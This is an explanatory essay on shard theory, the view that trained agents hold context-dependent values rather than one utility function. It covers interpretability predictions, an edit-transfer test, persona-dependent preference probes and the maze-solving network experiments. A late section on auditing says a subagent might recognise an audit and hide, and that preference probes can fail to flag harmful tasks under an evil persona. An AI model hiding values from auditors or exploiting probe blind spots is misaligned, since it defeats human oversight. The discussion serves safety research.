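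Experimenters often can't be sure that a frame is irrelevant. *Framing Effects as Violations of Extensionality* argues that responding to a frame can be rational when somebody's choice of that frame conveys information. Wall colour can convey information too. If the cheese in blue mazes was usually out of reach during training, a unified mouse could treat blue walls as evidence that it can't reach the cheese and head for the corner with its weights unchanged. An experimenter therefore has to show that the agent predicts the same payoffs in both contexts, not just that the real payoffs are the same.

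This matters for the real maze network as well. Mini and colleagues concluded that it pursues "multiple, context-dependent goals" and suggested that policy networks in general may be well understood this way. That conclusion favours shard theory over a single goal only to the extent that the contexts do more than change the payoffs. Distance from the cheese, for example, affects the payoffs for any mouse that has a reason to arrive quickly.

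Two recent designs for artificial agents illustrate the difference between weights that vary with context and weights that stay fixed. Both take their list of values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory sorts human motivation into ten categories such as achievement, security and hedonism. In *Context-Value-Action Architecture for Value-Driven Large Language Model Agents* (2026), the context, including the agent's memories, triggers a set of ten activations, and the agent's action depends on both the context and these activations. This is close to having weights $g_i(x)$. The household agent in *Bridging Values and Behavior* (2026) has seven values, with weights that belong to its persona. Its motivation depends on measurable changes in the world, multiplied by these weights. Suppose cleaning adds 5 units of cleanliness and reading adds 2 units of knowledge. A persona that gives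 cleanliness a weight of 1 and knowledge a weight of 2 scores these at 5 and 4, so it cleans. Once the house is nearly clean and cleaning would add only 1 unit, the same persona reads, even though its weights are unchanged.

These designs show that engineers can build either kind of agent. They are not evidence about which kind training produces, because the designers chose the structure themselves.

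### Shards and subagents

An agent can have several parts without having contextual values. In a subagent model, the agent contains smaller agents, each with its own utility function. If one subagent wants juice, another wants company, and their influence is fixed, the whole agent maximises a weighted sum of the two utility functions, which is itself a utility function. Similarly, a well-known economic model of temptation represents a person as torn between a considered preference $u$ and a temptation $v$, but the person chooses from any given menu as if maximising $u+v$, so the conflict can't be seen in those choices.

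Shards can also do less on their own than subagents can. Pope and Turner estimated that most shards are optimisers only to the extent that a bacterium or a thermostat is. A thermostat turns on the heating when the room is cold, but it won't stop anyone from unplugging it. A juice subagent would look for juice in every situation and might try to weaken its rivals, whereas a typical juice shard is inactive most of the time and relies on a world model and a planner that it shares with other shards. Lawrence Chan, in the 2022 summary of the theory, added that shards by default do no planning or search and only carry out strategies learned through reinforcement.

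Shard theory overlaps with some subagent models of the human mind, which also include parts that are mostly inactive, compete through bids and run on habit. Chan agreed that these models are closer to shard theory than to the subagent models he had in mind.

Some proponents describe shards as pieces of one utility function that is too complicated for a brain to store whole, with each piece activating when a relevant opportunity appears. On this reading, contextual activation may only save effort. If nothing a baby can do would affect its chance of getting juice, its juice value scores every action equally, and turning that value off changes no choice. An agent built this way could make the same choices as a unified agent even though its internal activity varied a great deal between contexts. Finding that a circuit for some value turns on and off is therefore not enough to show that the agent's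 standard of choice changes.

### Heuristics and planning

Shard theory claims that shards care about different things, which they pick out with concepts in the agent's world model. This is more specific than saying that a network contains a collection of heuristics, or rules of thumb. Almost any policy can be split into fragments of the form "in this situation, do that", and Chan pointed out that this is true even of a perfectly rational agent's policy. In the weighted model, a heuristic such as "turn right at junctions" scores a movement, whereas a cheese value scores what the world model predicts the movement will lead to. If someone mirrored the maze, the cheese value would therefore favour turning left without any new training. Chan found the claim that shards care about different things less convincing, since his own motivation didn't seem to him to divide into parts such as a juice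 shard and an ice-cream shard.

Turner holds that shards can also drive general machinery for consequentialist planning, which means choosing actions for their predicted consequences. He uses "goal" for something a plan aims at on behalf of one or more values, as when someone who values a friendship makes it a goal to see the friend more often. Turner accepts that people will eventually have AI systems that act autonomously to achieve certain tasks, but he rejects the stronger prediction that these systems will have the internal structure described by older alignment theory. In his view, an agent uses utility to trade off one opportunity against another in a given context, such as eating ice cream against making diamonds, and does not pursue it as a target everywhere.

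A planner with contextual values can thus be as far-sighted as a unified one. The two behave differently when the context changes partway through a plan. Suppose the mouse sets out for the cheese and enters a corridor with blue walls. A unified mouse will keep going unless it learns something new about its chances, but a contextual mouse may turn towards the corner even though its predictions haven't changed.

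### Ngo's objection

In January 2024 Ngo argued that shard theory is neither a theory nor a hypothesis. Taken literally, he wrote, it mostly restates a default assumption among machine learning researchers, especially those sceptical of deep learning, that neural networks are "just a set of heuristics". He thought a more useful version would describe heuristics combining into small subagents, and these into larger ones, with each level more goal-directed than the one below. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, described intelligence similarly in *Society of Mind*. Ngo said the theory's advocates instead insisted that shards are just collections of subshards, not full subagents. In his view, they were so intent on rebutting the picture of a rational maximiser that they ignored the most interesting question, which is how rational agents emerge from collections of shards.

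Ngo's essay *Value systematization* gives an example of what such a theory would have to cover. Someone starts out valuing honesty for its own sake. They later become a utilitarian, conclude that honesty matters only as a means to welfare, and begin to lie whenever lying is useful. Nobody could predict this change from a list of the person's early values and the contexts that activate each one. For this reason, Ngo is sceptical of using shards to argue that the risk from AI is very low, though he considers research on them valuable.

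Another researcher, who thought shard theory better than both the heuristics picture and the rational-agent picture, had noticed the same gap. The theory starts with rules such as "if there is a diamond nearby, go to it" and ends with shards that have beliefs and desires and negotiate with one another. It leaves the original question of how simple rules turn into a rational agent unanswered, because it doesn't explain how those rules turn into shards that already act like agents.

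Turner replied that "assume heuristics" had always suggested to him an "ensemble of shallow statistical functions". In shard theory, heuristics chain and interlock until intelligence gradually develops out of them, and the order in which they form is important to the theory. He denied ignoring the question of how agents emerge, saying that he had once written about it in some detail but had got stuck and burned out before getting past the introductory material. More theory seemed less important to him while he hadn't yet confirmed that real systems develop several situational values at all, so he turned to experiments, including the work on the maze network. He had agreed, in reply to the earlier complaint about the gap, that it was substantial.

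The reply answers the objection that shard theory has no content. A network of shallow, unconnected rules would contradict the theory, and so would a network that applied the same weights in every context. The question of emergence remains open. The weighted model doesn't describe how $g_i$ and $v_i$ change as an agent learns more or reflects on its choices, so it can represent the honest person before the change and the utilitarian afterwards, but not how one becomes the other. Shard theory doesn't yet explain that change either.

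## What interpretability should find, and what would count against shard theory

Any pattern of choices fits some utility function, so evidence for or against contextual values has to come from inside the network and from what changes when researchers alter it. After the maze experiments, Turner wrote that shard theory had led the team to look for several goals that activate in certain contexts, activation that is predictable from past reinforcement, and goals built from small circuits that can be manipulated separately. The theory also holds that shards share a planner and a world model, which implies two further predictions, about how cleanly researchers can edit one value and whether any single edit can change an agent's preferences in every context.

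### Five predictions

The predictions are easier to state with an example. Suppose a household robot's designers first rewarded it for clearing up in the kitchen and then, separately, for clearing up in the garden. In both places, they also rewarded it for bringing its owner drinks.

The first item on Turner's list is that several representations drive the agent's choices. Altering one set of the robot's activations should make it tidy less, and altering another should make it fetch fewer drinks.

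The number of such representations researchers find depends partly on their method. Sparse dictionary learning, a popular way to break activations into parts, trains a small second network to rewrite them as a combination of a few directions from a large learned list. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe how one direction can split into several, so that "cats" becomes Siamese cats, Persian cats and Maine Coons. A value for tidiness could similarly split into crumbs, dishes and leaves. The number of pieces therefore matters less than whether they push the agent toward different outcomes and whether their relative strength changes with context.

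Turner also expects past reinforcement to predict which value activates. The robot's value of kitchen tidiness should affect its behavior most in rooms like the kitchens where it earned reward, even if a living room is just as messy and as easy to clear. Developers can check this if they log the updates made during training. A record of rewards alone could miss some of them because, as Leon Lang points out in his summary of shard theory, some algorithms strengthen an action whenever it leads to a state they rate higher than the previous one, even if no reward arrives. Researchers would also have to choose a measure of similarity before looking at the results, because any two rooms are alike in some respect.

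The robot will have learned to wipe crumbs, stack plates and close cupboards in different episodes. Turner expects researchers to be able to edit such subshards separately, for example to stop the robot wiping without stopping it stacking. We can also infer that a shard should contain redundant parts, which do the same job, because nothing in a reinforcement update removes duplicates. Mini and colleagues found redundancy in the maze network, where eleven grids of activations track the cheese and other mechanisms, which the team didn't identify, also lead the mouse to it. Redundancy makes a failed edit hard to interpret, because when researchers disable one part, others may do the same job.

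If the robot's values share one planner and one world model, removing its interest in tidiness should leave it able to find the sink and as keen on fetching drinks as before. This too is an inference, and it holds only within a fixed situation. Someone who stops caring about their health stops avoiding the sweet shop, so their craving for sweets activates more often, even though it is no stronger in front of the shop than before. Researchers should therefore compare the edited and unedited agents in the same situations, not over whole days.

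If an agent has no fixed standard of choice, no single site upstream of its actions' total scores should set how it trades tidiness against drinks in every context. Shard theory rules out only such an upstream site, because any agent that takes one action has to combine its influences somewhere. In the weighted model, they combine in each action's total score. Adding 5 to the total for "fetch a drink" would make the robot fetch more drinks in every context, whatever had produced the total, so the effect of such an edit is not evidence for a utility function.

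| Shard theory's prediction | Stated or inferred | One utility function | Subagents | Plain heuristics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several representations drive choice | Stated | Possible, as terms of one scoring | Yes, each with its own goal and planning | Yes, but they favour movements, not outcomes |
| Activation tracks resemblance to past reinforcement | Stated | No, influence depends only on what is at stake | No, each is active wherever it can advance its goal | Yes |
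| A value has redundant parts that researchers can edit separately | Separate editing stated, redundancy inferred | No clear prediction | Parts should depend on one another, as in any planner | Yes |
| Removing one value leaves the others and general competence intact | Inferred | Yes, if the function is separate from the planner | The removed subagent's planning goes too | No, the skill disappears with the rule |
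| No single site upstream of the tally re-ranks choices everywhere | Inferred | Such a site may exist | Only if one site sets every subagent's influence | No such site |

Some of these findings would be weak evidence either way. Finding several representations that drive choice would fit every column, because one utility function can have many terms. Redundancy is almost as uninformative. Sharkey and colleagues report that single neurons often respond to several unrelated features and that some representations may span several layers, so even a single objective could look scattered. Failing to find the site in the last row is also weak evidence for shards, because a perfectly coherent agent doesn't need to store a utility function.

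The evidence would favor shard theory over both a single utility function and heuristics only if the same value passed two tests. First, its activation must follow past reinforcement when the payoffs are equal. That would count against a single utility function, but heuristics would activate in the same way. Second, researchers must be able to remove the value without harming the agent's skills, which would count against heuristics but not against a utility function. To tell a shard from a subagent, researchers would also need evidence on whether the value does its own planning.

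### An edit-transfer test

To test the last prediction, researchers could find the direction in the robot's activations that drives tidying in the kitchen, remove it, and measure how the robot's choices there change. They would then make the same edit in the garden. The garden must offer a choice that tidiness could affect, such as whether to rake leaves or fetch a drink, because otherwise the edit would change nothing whichever theory is right.

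Let $p$ be the probability that the robot chooses to tidy before the edit and $p'$ the probability afterwards. A convenient measure of the edit's effect is the change in log-odds, where the odds are the probability of tidying divided by the probability of the alternative:

$$\Delta = \log\frac{p'}{1-p'} - \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The transfer ratio $T = \Delta_{\text{garden}} / \Delta_{\text{kitchen}}$ then compares the two contexts. With invented numbers, three possible outcomes look like this:

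| Outcome | Tidying in the kitchen, before and after | Tidying in the garden, before and after | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard for both places | 80% → 40% | 70% → 28% | 1.0 |
| Partly shared | 80% → 40% | 70% → 50% | 0.5 |
| Separate values | 80% → 40% | 70% → 68% | 0.05 |

Percentages alone could mislead. If the robot had tidied the garden 98% of the time before the edit, an edit with the same force would lower that to only 89%. The transfer ratio would still be 1, even though the drop would be 9 points in the garden and 40 in the kitchen.

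In the weighted model, removing value $i$ lowers the log-odds of action $a$ over action $b$ by $g_i(x)\,[v_i(a)-v_i(b)]$. The transfer ratio therefore depends on how active the value is in each context and on how differently it scores the two actions there. If raking the leaves would make the garden only slightly tidier, a robot with one fixed standard would also show a low ratio. Researchers first have to find choices for which the robot itself predicts equal gains in tidiness.

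They also have to repeat the test with another value. Suppose tidiness has a ratio of 0.5. If the robot's interest in drinks also has a ratio of 0.5, being in the garden halves both weights and leaves the robot's preferences unchanged. If the ratio for drinks is 1.5, being in the garden changes the trade-off between tidiness and drinks, as shard theory predicts. Two ordinary controls are worth adding: an edit of the same size in a random direction, and a check that the edited robot can still do its chores when told to.

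A ratio near 0 would show that tidying in the two places relies on different mechanisms, but the network could still hold two copies of one standard, one for each place. To rule that out, researchers would need to show that the unedited robot also trades tidiness against drinks at different rates in the two places when it predicts the same payoffs. A ratio near 1 for a single value would not count against shard theory, since a shard may activate in many contexts. Ratios near 1 for every value and every pair of contexts would count against it, because an agent whose values keep the same weights in every context is unified.

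Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, ran a related experiment on Gemma 3 27B, a language model from Google. They had the model repeatedly choose which of two tasks to complete, and used the choices to fit a utility score to each task. They then trained a linear probe to predict the scores from the model's activations. Their contexts were personas, characters the model is prompted to play, and they trained the probe on the default persona, a helpful assistant. To steer a choice, they added the probe's direction to the activations on one task's words and subtracted it from those on the other's.

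Under the default persona, moving from the strongest negative setting to the strongest positive one raised the chance that the model picked the steered task from about 1% to about 99%. Under six other personas, the same direction raised it from about 5% to about 95% on average. On the log-odds scale, the second change is roughly 0.6 times the first, though this ratio is imprecise because the percentages are so close to 0 and 100.

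The direction behaves more like a tally than like the site that shard theory excludes, though it may resemble both. When Gilg and colleagues prompted the model to play an evil character, the probe scored harmful tasks above harmless ones, the reverse of its scores under the default persona. So the direction seems to represent how much the current persona favours a task, while something else in the network, which depends on the persona, determines what it favours. Shards that bid into a shared tally would produce this result, but so would one utility function that treats the persona as a fact about the situation. The experiment does count against the view that each persona has entirely separate machinery for choosing. The sharing is incomplete, however, since each probe's predictions lean towards the persona that supplied its training data.

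### Three confounds

An edit aimed at a value may change a belief instead. Suppose the edited robot stops wiping the kitchen counter. Perhaps it no longer cares about tidiness, which in the model means a lower weight $g_i$, or perhaps it now represents the counter as clean, which lowers $v_i$ for wiping. That choice alone can't distinguish the two edits, but other choices that depend on whether the counter is clean can. A robot that represents the counter as clean should also be willing to prepare food on it, whereas one that has only lost interest in tidiness should still avoid this for the sake of hygiene. The same ambiguity underlies the dispute about whether editing one activation in the maze network moved the mouse's goal or only its belief about where the cheese was.

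This mistake biases the edit-transfer test in favour of shard theory. A false belief about the kitchen counter has no bearing on the leaves in the garden, so the transfer ratio would be close to 0 even in a robot with one fixed utility function. The steering experiment on Gemma could have the same problem. Its probe also separates true statements from false ones, which Gilg and colleagues take as evidence that it generalises. That is reasonable if the model's default persona prefers true statements, but the direction might also partly encode whether the model represents a statement as true.

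A probe can also predict choices from information about the options that the network represents but doesn't use in choosing. If the robot nearly always chooses chores that involve water, a probe that detects water will predict its choices well in the kitchen and badly in a dry garden. The drop in accuracy would look like a value switching off, even though the robot's preferences hadn't changed.

As a safeguard, Gilg and colleagues tested how much a description alone can explain. They trained a second probe on the output of a separate text-encoding model, which represents what a task is about but has no information about Gemma's preferences. Under the default persona, Gemma's probe scored harmful tasks 4.52 below harmless ones, and the encoder's probe scored them 3.23 below. Under the evil persona, Gemma's probe scored harmful tasks 1.15 above harmless ones, while the encoder's still scored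 them 1.01 below. So the reversal probably doesn't come from the wording of the conversation alone. The comparison is useful because the encoder's probe can reverse, as it did for true and false statements when a prompt told the model to lie.

Researchers may also miss a value because they look only for single directions. According to Sharkey and colleagues, other work has refuted the assumption that every feature is one-dimensional. Suppose the robot's tidying depends on the time of day, and its network represents the hours as points on a ring, like the numbers on a clock, which requires two directions. Removing the horizontal direction makes three o'clock indistinguishable from nine o'clock but leaves noon and six o'clock as far apart as before. A researcher who tested the edited robot only at noon and six would find no change and might conclude that its tidying doesn't depend on the time.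 Similarly, if one direction of a value matters in the kitchen and another in the garden, removing the first will give a low transfer ratio even though both belong to the same value.

The choice of data can also hide a value. Sharkey and colleagues cite work in which sparse dictionaries trained on ordinary text generally lacked a good direction for refusing harmful requests, while dictionaries trained on chat transcripts had one. Patching can miss whatever is the same in both runs. If researchers take activations from a run on "the capital of Italy is" and insert them into a run on "the capital of France is", they learn which parts of the network carry the country, but not which parts carry the fact that the answer is a city, because that is true in both runs. Patching between contexts would likewise miss a standard of choice that stayed the same in every context, so an experimenter who looks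 for values this way will find things that vary with context whether or not the agent also has a fixed utility function.

Pope said on AXRP that people's values lie partly in how they rank plans and partly in which plans occur to them. Someone who wants their mother out of a burning building thinks of firefighters carrying her out, and never thinks of an explosion that throws her body clear. If some of an agent's values only affect which plans occur to it, a probe that predicts how it scores its options would miss them. Daniel Filan, the host, objected that habit and convenience also affect which plans come to mind, and asked how to tell those influences from values. Pope answered that people treat a tendency as a value largely when they, or those around them, endorse it. That may describe how people use the word, but it doesn't give a researcher anything to look for in a network.

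### Whether a shard can explain anything

Shard theory would predict nothing if its proponents could invent a shard for any behaviour. Pope and colleagues anticipated this objection with a made-up claim that people become timid around sunflowers. A shard for that behaviour would need a history in which being timid around sunflowers led to reward. People have no such history, so the theory implies that the claim is false. A proponent made the same point about experiments in which people obeyed cruel orders. In the proponent's account, people obey an authoritative man in a lab coat because the situation resembles earlier ones in which deferring to authority was rewarded. It would count against the theory if ordinary people became especially deferential around chihuahuas.

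One critic objected that sunflowers resemble many things people have met before, such as calm countryside, flowers in films, and places that are not school or work. When a defender asked how such experiences could make anyone timid around sunflowers, the critic suggested that people might have learned timidity around nature in general and come to treat sunflowers as a symbol of it. The critic also argued that if the theory can account for sunflower timidity, it explains everything, and if it can't, it leaves too little room for people to react to things by thinking about them.

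The sunflower reply is weaker when the theorist has more freedom to decide what happened in the past and what resembles it. That freedom is large for people, because nobody has a record of everything that ever rewarded a person. It can be close to zero for a small agent trained only by reinforcement, because the developers can log every update. If they also fix a measure of similarity first, they can predict which shards the agent shouldn't have. The reply therefore works better for the mouse in the maze than for the people it was written about. It is weakest for large language models, whose training text describes almost every situation and almost every response to it. A theorist could find a precedent there for nearly anything, including timidity around sunflowers.

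Another defender, when a reader asked for falsifiable predictions, conceded that the theory doesn't rule out large ranges of values or actions, since different histories can produce very different shards. The defender thought the theory was best falsified through its assumptions, and would fail, for example, if the brain turned out not to use reinforcement learning. That example could test the theory as applied to humans, but not to AI, because developers already know they trained the agent with reinforcement learning.

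Suppose researchers found a contextual value in a network and showed that no past reinforcement could have produced it. By definition it wouldn't be a shard, so a defender could say that it has nothing to do with the theory. Lang objected that "shard" risks being only a name for certain computations in a trained agent, and that a definition is not a theorem. The theory needs the additional claim that shards account for most of what influences an agent's decisions. A strong influence without a history of reinforcement would then count as evidence against the theory.

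### What would refute each claim

Lang recommends treating shard theory as a collection of related claims and assessing each separately. This is good advice, since one experiment could refute some of the claims without refuting the rest. None of the refutations below would be conclusive until researchers had dealt with the three confounds.

- *An agent's values change in relative weight from one context to another.* This would be false of an agent whose transfer ratios were close to 1 for every value, across contexts with very different training histories and matched payoffs.
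- *Past reinforcement predicts which value is active.* Researchers could score new situations by their similarity to those in the training log, and then do the same with a shuffled log. If the real log predicted activation no better than the shuffled one, the claim would fail.
- *Shards respond to things in the world model.* If repainting the kitchen stopped the robot tidying, although the robot still represented the mess and predicted that wiping would remove it, its tidiness would be a response to the paint. An agent in which most influences behaved like this would be a collection of plain heuristics.
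- *Reward is not what the agent is after.* Suppose editing the agent's representation of whatever grades it redirected its choices in every context, including those with no visible grader, while editing its representations of mess and drinks changed nothing once the grades were held fixed. That agent would be a reward optimizer.
- *Subshards can be edited separately.* The evidence against this would be a value that only ever weakened as a whole, so that any edit which reduced wiping also reduced stacking in the same proportion.
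- *Shards share a planner and a world model.* This would fail if removing a value regularly destroyed the skills that served it, so that a robot which had lost its interest in tidiness could no longer clear a table even for the sake of something else it wanted.
- *The reward schedule determines which values form.* Training several agents on the same schedule from different random starting weights would refute this if they ended up with different values that nobody could predict.

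There is already some reason to doubt the last claim. Lawrence Chan pointed to small networks that learn a form of addition by combining waves of a few frequencies. Several of them, trained on the same data in the same way, ended up using different frequencies, and the number they used ranged from three to five. An identical training history therefore didn't determine how the networks worked internally, though the parallel with values is loose because these networks only add numbers.

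The claims also differ in how much of the theory depends on them. If subshards were inseparable, Turner would have to revise his description of what shards are made of, but the rest of the theory could stand. If relative weights didn't change with context, the theory's account of values would no longer be distinctive. The argument that agents don't automatically pursue reward could still survive, because a unified agent may care about something other than reward.

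### What an auditor would have to do

An auditor checking an AI system for dangerous goals would work differently under each of the rival views. If the system has one utility function and stores it in a form that researchers can find, the auditor has one place to look. What the auditor learned there would apply in every context, including untested ones, but a mistake would be serious because it would also apply in every context.

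If values are contextual, the auditor has to search through contexts, and a harmful value may be inactive in all the ones tested. Suppose a harmful value activates in a fraction $q$ of contexts. An auditor who tests $n$ contexts at random will miss it with probability

$$(1-q)^n$$

If $q$ is one in 10,000, an auditor who tests 1,000 contexts has a 90% chance of missing the value. The auditor would need about 30,000 tests for a 95% chance of finding it.

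Shard theory could shorten the search if past reinforcement predicts activation. The auditor could search the training record for situations in which something harmful might have earned reward, then test similar contexts. If this narrowed the search to 2% of contexts without excluding any in which the value activates, about 600 tests would be enough. Under the subagent picture, random testing could fail altogether, because a subagent that can plan might recognise an audit and hide.

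Contextual values also make it harder to use probes as alarms. Gilg and colleagues warn that what their preference direction encodes shifts with the persona. Suppose an auditor trained a probe on the default persona and took a high score to mean that the model was doing something benign. Under the evil persona, harmful tasks would tend to get the higher scores, so the probe would fail to flag them.

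An inactive value still exists in the network's weights, so in principle an auditor could find it without reproducing the context that activates it. Current tools are poorly suited to this. Sharkey and colleagues observe that interpretability research has concentrated on activations and paid little attention to how the weights produce them. A method that reads activations can detect a value only on inputs that activate it.

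## The maze-solving network

Turner's team first looked for shards in a network trained to steer a mouse through mazes to cheese. Langosco and colleagues had trained fifteen such networks, varying the size of the top-right region where the cheese could appear during training from a single square to 15 by 15. Mini and colleagues, whom Turner supervised, mainly studied the network trained with the 5-by-5 region.

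That network has 3.5 million weights and 15 convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. At each step it receives a picture of the whole maze, with no memory of earlier ones. The mazes have no loops, so there is only one shortest path between any two squares, and the mouse always starts at the bottom left. Reaching the cheese earned a reward of 10 and ended the episode. After 200 million training steps, the mouse reached the cheese almost every time. In the tests, the cheese could be anywhere in the maze.

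### Predictions made in advance

Shortly before the results came out in March 2023, Turner, who posts online as TurnTrout, used *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* to ask readers to commit to forecasts. The team had already finished a first round of experiments, and its members had written down their own predictions along the way.

The central question had three possible answers: the network plans towards a single objective, it has several goals that different contexts activate, or it has something stranger than either. Readers' credences ranged from 0.5% to 80% for the single objective and from 15% to 60% for several contextual goals. The reader who gave the single objective 0.5% gave 99% to something stranger.

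Readers agreed much more on a broader question, whether the team would conclude that the policy combined at least two sub-policies, one roughly for reaching the cheese and one for reaching the corner. Those who gave a probability put it at 60% or higher. Finding two tendencies therefore does little to distinguish shard theory's predictions from what other people familiar with neural networks already expected.

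### When the mouse goes for the cheese

Mini and colleagues ran the network in 10,000 random mazes and kept those with a decision square, the fork where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. They dropped mazes with the cheese inside the training region, which left 5,239. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these.

The team then fitted a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. It used three features: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner, the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. A larger value of any of the three made the mouse less likely to go for the cheese.

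| Features in the regression | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (always guess "cheese") | 71.4% |
| All three | 82.4% |
| Without cheese-to-corner distance | 75.9% |
| Without steps to the cheese | 81.9% |
| Without straight-line distance to the cheese | 81.7% |

The three features together remove about 38% of the guesser's mistakes. The most important is how close the cheese is to the corner. In one maze the mouse makes a four-square detour for cheese near the corner, while in another it passes up cheese that is only two squares off its route but further from the corner. The same effect appeared in all thirteen networks the team compared, which were trained with regions from 3 by 3 to 15 by 15.

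This is the behavioural result that fits shard theory best. Reward had always arrived near that corner, and cheese attracts the mouse more strongly the more its position resembles the rewarded ones. A single utility function could still produce the pattern. The team described one candidate, in which the mouse gains a little value on every step from being near the corner, gains a fixed amount for touching the cheese, discounts the future, and doesn't know that the cheese ends the episode. Such a mouse could get nearby cheese without leaving the corner area but would have to give up time there to reach cheese farther away. The team doubted that this function would fit the mouse's choices in detail. They thought it deserved a fair test but didn't report one.

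Turner drew a second conclusion from the same behaviour, in the discussion below Mini and colleagues' first write-up. When the cheese was always in the corner square, going to the corner and going to the cheese earned the same reward. In the 5-by-5 setting, a mouse that reached the region and stopped would often miss the cheese, yet the network still learned an attraction to the corner. Turner took this to refute the view that training selects so strongly for reward that other influences only decide between policies that earn the maximum. A reader asked whether anyone held that view, since it would imply that networks just memorise their training data. The result does show that a tendency can survive training even if it isn't enough to earn the reward by itself, as long as it helps alongside others.

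"Cheese plus corner" also oversimplifies this mouse's behavior. In some mazes it goes to neither, and it often settles somewhere below the corner. Mini and colleagues admitted that they had at first dismissed such mazes as exceptions because they had expected to find two goals.

### Straight-line distance

The most theoretically interesting of the three features is the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. Suppose a mouse has fixed values for the cheese and the corner, and discounts each by how long it takes to get there. If $V$ is the value of a destination and $d$ is the number of steps to it, its present worth is

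$$\gamma^{d}\, V$$

where $\gamma$ is a number a little below 1. Let $\gamma$ be 0.9, let the cheese be worth 10 and lie eight steps away, and let the corner be worth 6 and lie six steps away. The cheese is then worth 4.3 at the fork and the corner 3.2, so the mouse goes for the cheese. It makes no difference whether the cheese is eight squares off down a straight corridor or two squares off behind a wall.

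If the cheese behind the wall attracts the real mouse more, this simple utility function is wrong. A shard could explain the stronger attraction. In training, the mouse mostly earned reward by moving towards cheese that was close by in the picture, so visual closeness could have become part of what activates its tendency to seek cheese. Turner had proposed testing for this effect before the project began, and Mini and colleagues counted it as a success for shard-theory reasoning.

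The effect was also predictable from the architecture. One reader of the forecasting post expected straight-line distance to matter and path distance not to, reasoning that a convolutional network would find it easiest to learn "go to the cheese when nearby". This reader had talked to the team and warned that the forecast might not be entirely independent. The effect can also be explained without shards. A convolutional network may be bad at counting steps through a winding maze and use visual closeness as a rough substitute. If so, a mouse with one fixed utility function would show the same effect because it estimates path length poorly.

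The effect of straight-line distance is also the least certain of the three. Step count and straight-line distance have a correlation of 0.886 in these mazes, so their effects are hard to separate. In a longer statistical analysis in April 2023, the team reported strong evidence for the other two influences but had low confidence in this one. On a second batch of 10,000 runs, dropping straight-line distance did not reduce the regression's accuracy. When the team lengthened a path by hand without changing the straight-line distances, the mouse was reliably less likely to head for the cheese. Changing the straight-line distance while keeping the path length fixed was harder and gave mixed results.

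The evidence from the sister networks is inconclusive. Mini and colleagues repeated the regression on about 550 mazes for each of the thirteen networks. In all thirteen, more steps to the cheese predicted a lower chance of reaching it. Greater straight-line distance also predicted a lower chance in nine networks, but it had no effect in three and predicted a higher chance in one.

A better test would follow the mouse through a single maze. The team suspected that the mouse's priorities shift as it moves. Such a shift would be hard to reconcile with any fixed utility function, because the network sees the whole maze from the start and gets no new information along the way. Statistics from the decision square alone can't show whether the priorities shift, and the team left the question for later.

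### Channels that track the cheese

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels. Each channel is a 16-by-16 grid of activations that corresponds roughly to a map of the maze, so the layer has 32,768 activations in all. Mini and colleagues picked out the eleven cheese-tracking channels by eye. In each one, a patch of positive activations follows the cheese, most clearly in channel 55.

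The researchers tested these channels by resampling, which means overwriting their values with values from another maze. If the eleven channels carry only the cheese's position, resampling should do nothing when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes, and should often redirect the mouse when it isn't. Across 200 mazes, resampling changed the most likely action at the decision square in 40% of cases when the cheese positions differed and in 11% when they matched. So the channels mostly carry the cheese's position, but they also carry something else that affects the mouse.

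A second measure gave a weaker result. The team averaged the change in action probabilities over every square of 30 mazes:

| Channels overwritten | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The eleven cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Only the cheese channels respond to the position of the cheese. But if they carried no other information, the 0.88% should be close to zero, and it is higher than the figure for channels about which the team had no hypothesis. Turner found this result weaker than he would have expected. The team's explanation is that it had picked channels with an unusually large effect on behaviour, and that averaging over all squares hides big changes at a few important ones. Both points are reasonable, and the decision-square figures are more relevant to the mouse's choice between destinations.

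The best-known result of the project is that changing one activation can send the mouse somewhere else. The team set a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5, a value tuned by hand on one maze, and the mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure how well this works, they took the shortest path to the target and computed the geometric mean of the probabilities of its steps:

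$$P_{\text{path}} = \Big(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\Big)^{1/t}$$

Here $t$ is the number of steps and $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability that the mouse takes the right step at square $i$. In 13-by-13 mazes, editing channel 55 gave an average of 0.647 over all target squares, and editing all eleven channels gave 0.695. These figures are per step, so a mouse that took each correct step with probability 0.647 would complete a ten-step path without a wrong move only about 1% of the time, though it could still reach the target after correcting itself.

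Moving the real cheese to the target worked better than either edit, so the team inferred that it had missed some of the redundant mechanisms. The edits worked less well the further the target was from the path to the top-right corner. Turner estimated off the cuff that edits to about eleven activations would succeed around 50% of the time for the top left of a maze and 14% for the bottom right. One forecaster had been 75% confident that the success rate would be below a third in both places, which on Turner's estimate was right for the bottom right but wrong for the top left.

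The mouse ignores a false cheese signal in the same kinds of places where it ignores real cheese. Whatever makes distant cheese influence the mouse less therefore seems to act on the output of these channels.

Some evidence suggests that the cheese-seeking machinery has separate parts. Mini and colleagues found that setting channel 55 to zero weakened cheese-seeking slightly but reliably, without other visible effects. Editing channel 88 had much the same effect as editing channel 55, whereas editing channel 42 affected the mouse only in certain parts of the maze. The team called these channels candidate subshards of a cheese shard. Their differences fit that description, but the team didn't trace how later layers use any of them.

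### The cheese vector and the top-right vector

The team also used steering vectors. It computed a "cheese vector" by placing the mouse at its starting square and subtracting the layer's activations without cheese from those with cheese. It then subtracted this fixed vector from the layer's activations at every step. Across 100 mazes, Mini and colleagues found that this greatly reduced the probability of the mouse turning towards the cheese at the decision square. Random changes of similar size just made the mouse's movements incoherent.

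Peli Grietzer, a member of the team, observed that the corner attracts the mouse more strongly when an open path reaches the extreme top right. This led to a second vector. Turner recorded the activations on a maze with such a path added, subtracted those on the original maze, and added the difference to the activations in other situations. Turner had given this first attempt a 30% chance of working, but it worked, and the mouse went to the extreme top right in mazes where it had previously stopped short.

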